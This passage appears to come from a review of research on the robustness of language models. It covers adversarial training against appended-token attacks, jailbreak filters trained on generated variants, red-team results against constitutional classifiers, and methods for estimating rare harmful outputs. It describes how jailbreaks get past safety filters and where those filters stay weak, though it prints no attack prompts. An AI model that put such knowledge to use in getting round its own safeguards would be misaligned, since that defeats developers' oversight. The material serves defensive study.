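Automated attacks allow much faster updates. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on tasks such as detecting spam. In each round of adversarial training, they used a program to attack 200 texts by adding ten tokens to the end of each, put the results in a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds, with only 1,000 attacked texts in total, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for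 every model size.

Ten added tokens are a far narrower set of perturbations than all possible stories, so the comparison with Ziegler and colleagues' project is unfair. Howe and colleagues' defence was also narrow. It carried over to a weaker search method that also added tokens at the end of the text. When the attack tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted attack tokens at the beginning.

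Increasing model size alone did not reliably defend against attacks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds no consistent benefit from size alone, in tests on three Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights.

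Larger models learned more from each attacked text. They reached a given robustness in fewer rounds than small models, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. A defender who pays people to find attacks may still prefer a large model because it needs fewer attacked texts, while one with cheap automated attacks may not.

Adversarial training took little computation compared with the original training. Attacks on spam classifiers succeeded half the time when each used a millionth of the model's original training computation. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as one attack, or 0.001% of the original training computation, cut the attacks' success rate to below 10%.

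Attackers still had the advantage as computation budgets grew. Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate, at every model size. The computation the attacker needed rose with model size, so very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates beyond the models they trained.

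### From one attack to its variants

If text attacks share causes, as many image failures seem to, one example of an attack might be enough to stop its variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies.

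A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants of each example, keeping the style but changing the request. Peng and colleagues trained a filter on these variants and on harmless prompts. The average success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% for modified strategies that the filter had never seen. False refusals rose only slightly.

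The variants were essential. When the researchers filled a training set of the same size by repeating the six originals, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants for each strategy, the average fell to about 1.3%. The variants are more like images generated by a diffusion model than copies with random noise added, because they draw on what the model that wrote them has learned about language.

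This doesn't show that six examples are enough to stop jailbreaks, because the modified strategies still resembled the originals and nobody designed them to beat the new filter. The approach also requires someone to notice a successful attack first, so it is a poor defence when a single success could do great harm. Training the guarded model itself may work less well than training a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to code.

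### Filters trained on generated examples

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated training data before any particular attack had appeared. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model write prompts and replies for each kind. Programs then paraphrased and translated these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They trained one filter to check users' prompts and another to check the model's replies.

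About 183 active participants attacked the first version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden test questions. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

A later version of the filters, trained with many more examples of permitted content and more kinds of alteration, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The test included techniques absent from the training data. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. At a fixed false-alarm rate, filters trained on more data caught more attacks, and those trained on more kinds of alteration generally did too.

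Harmless examples can make up most of the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on 1.26 million generated prompts. Of these, 35% are harmful, 17% are ordinary requests, and 48% are harmless prompts close to the boundary, such as innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared Anthropic's earlier design with three newer ones. They paid people to attack each system and counted a serious vulnerability when one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

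| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger filter if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

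The probe in the last row is a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal values, which the model computes anyway. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

More data seems to explain little of this progress. For the second system, Cunningham and colleagues reused their standard prompt filter and let it read the reply as well. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the generated examples, and adding more didn't improve it. Computation clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

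### Estimating failures too rare to sample

By the $3/p$ rule, a failure with a probability of one in a million takes about 3 million random prompts to find. Importance sampling can estimate its probability with far fewer. Let $P(x)$ be the normal probability of a prompt $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be its probability under a second distribution that produces more failures. The estimator draws prompts from $Q$ and corrects for the difference:

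$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\text{ fails}\}\right].$$

Suppose every failing prompt is 1,000 times as likely under $Q$. About 3,000 draws then give a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and each one drawn counts as a thousandth of a failure. It is hard to find a $Q$ that favours all the important failures, and the estimate will usually be too low if $Q$ almost never produces some of them.

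Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model would output one particular rare token, given prompts from a precisely defined distribution. In one of the models, the best importance-sampling method had an average error score of 2.2, compared with 6.5 for giving the same estimate every time. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal values scored 3.8. The best method varied with the kind of prompt.

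Webb and colleagues' splitting method searches for rare failures step by step. It relies on small changes to inputs, which are awkward to make in discrete text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling a model's internal values instead of its prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how likely the worst prompt will be to produce a forbidden reply when a model faces many more prompts than its developers tested. They measured this probability for each test prompt, even if the prompt never produced a forbidden reply in the test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one run gives the exact probability of a specific reply, however small.

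Let $p_n$ be the level of risk that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test prompts. As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The formula then predicts a risk of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

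In tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the forecasting method underestimated the worst prompt's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest. They also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the model.

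### The data needed to train rare failures away

As with pixel changes, a targeted search can find rare failures with little effort. Contractors using Ziegler and colleagues' tool found a failure of the first classifier every 13 minutes, whereas random sampling would take about 100,000 labelled sentences for a 95% chance of finding one. Developers could also use forecasts like Jones and colleagues' to pick out risky prompts before any of them has produced a harmful reply, and train on those first. But none of the three studies of rare outputs trained a model on the failures it estimated, so they don't show how many examples would be enough.

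The lower the failure rate, the more data developers need to verify it. Redwood Research's classifier may have learned the style of its attackers, and a test made of similar attacks can't rule that out. Testing on random outputs can, but developers would need about 3 million outputs with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Importance sampling might eventually reduce that number, though Wu and Hilton's results concern single tokens in small models. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At one failure per million, each billion queries would still produce about 1,000 failures.
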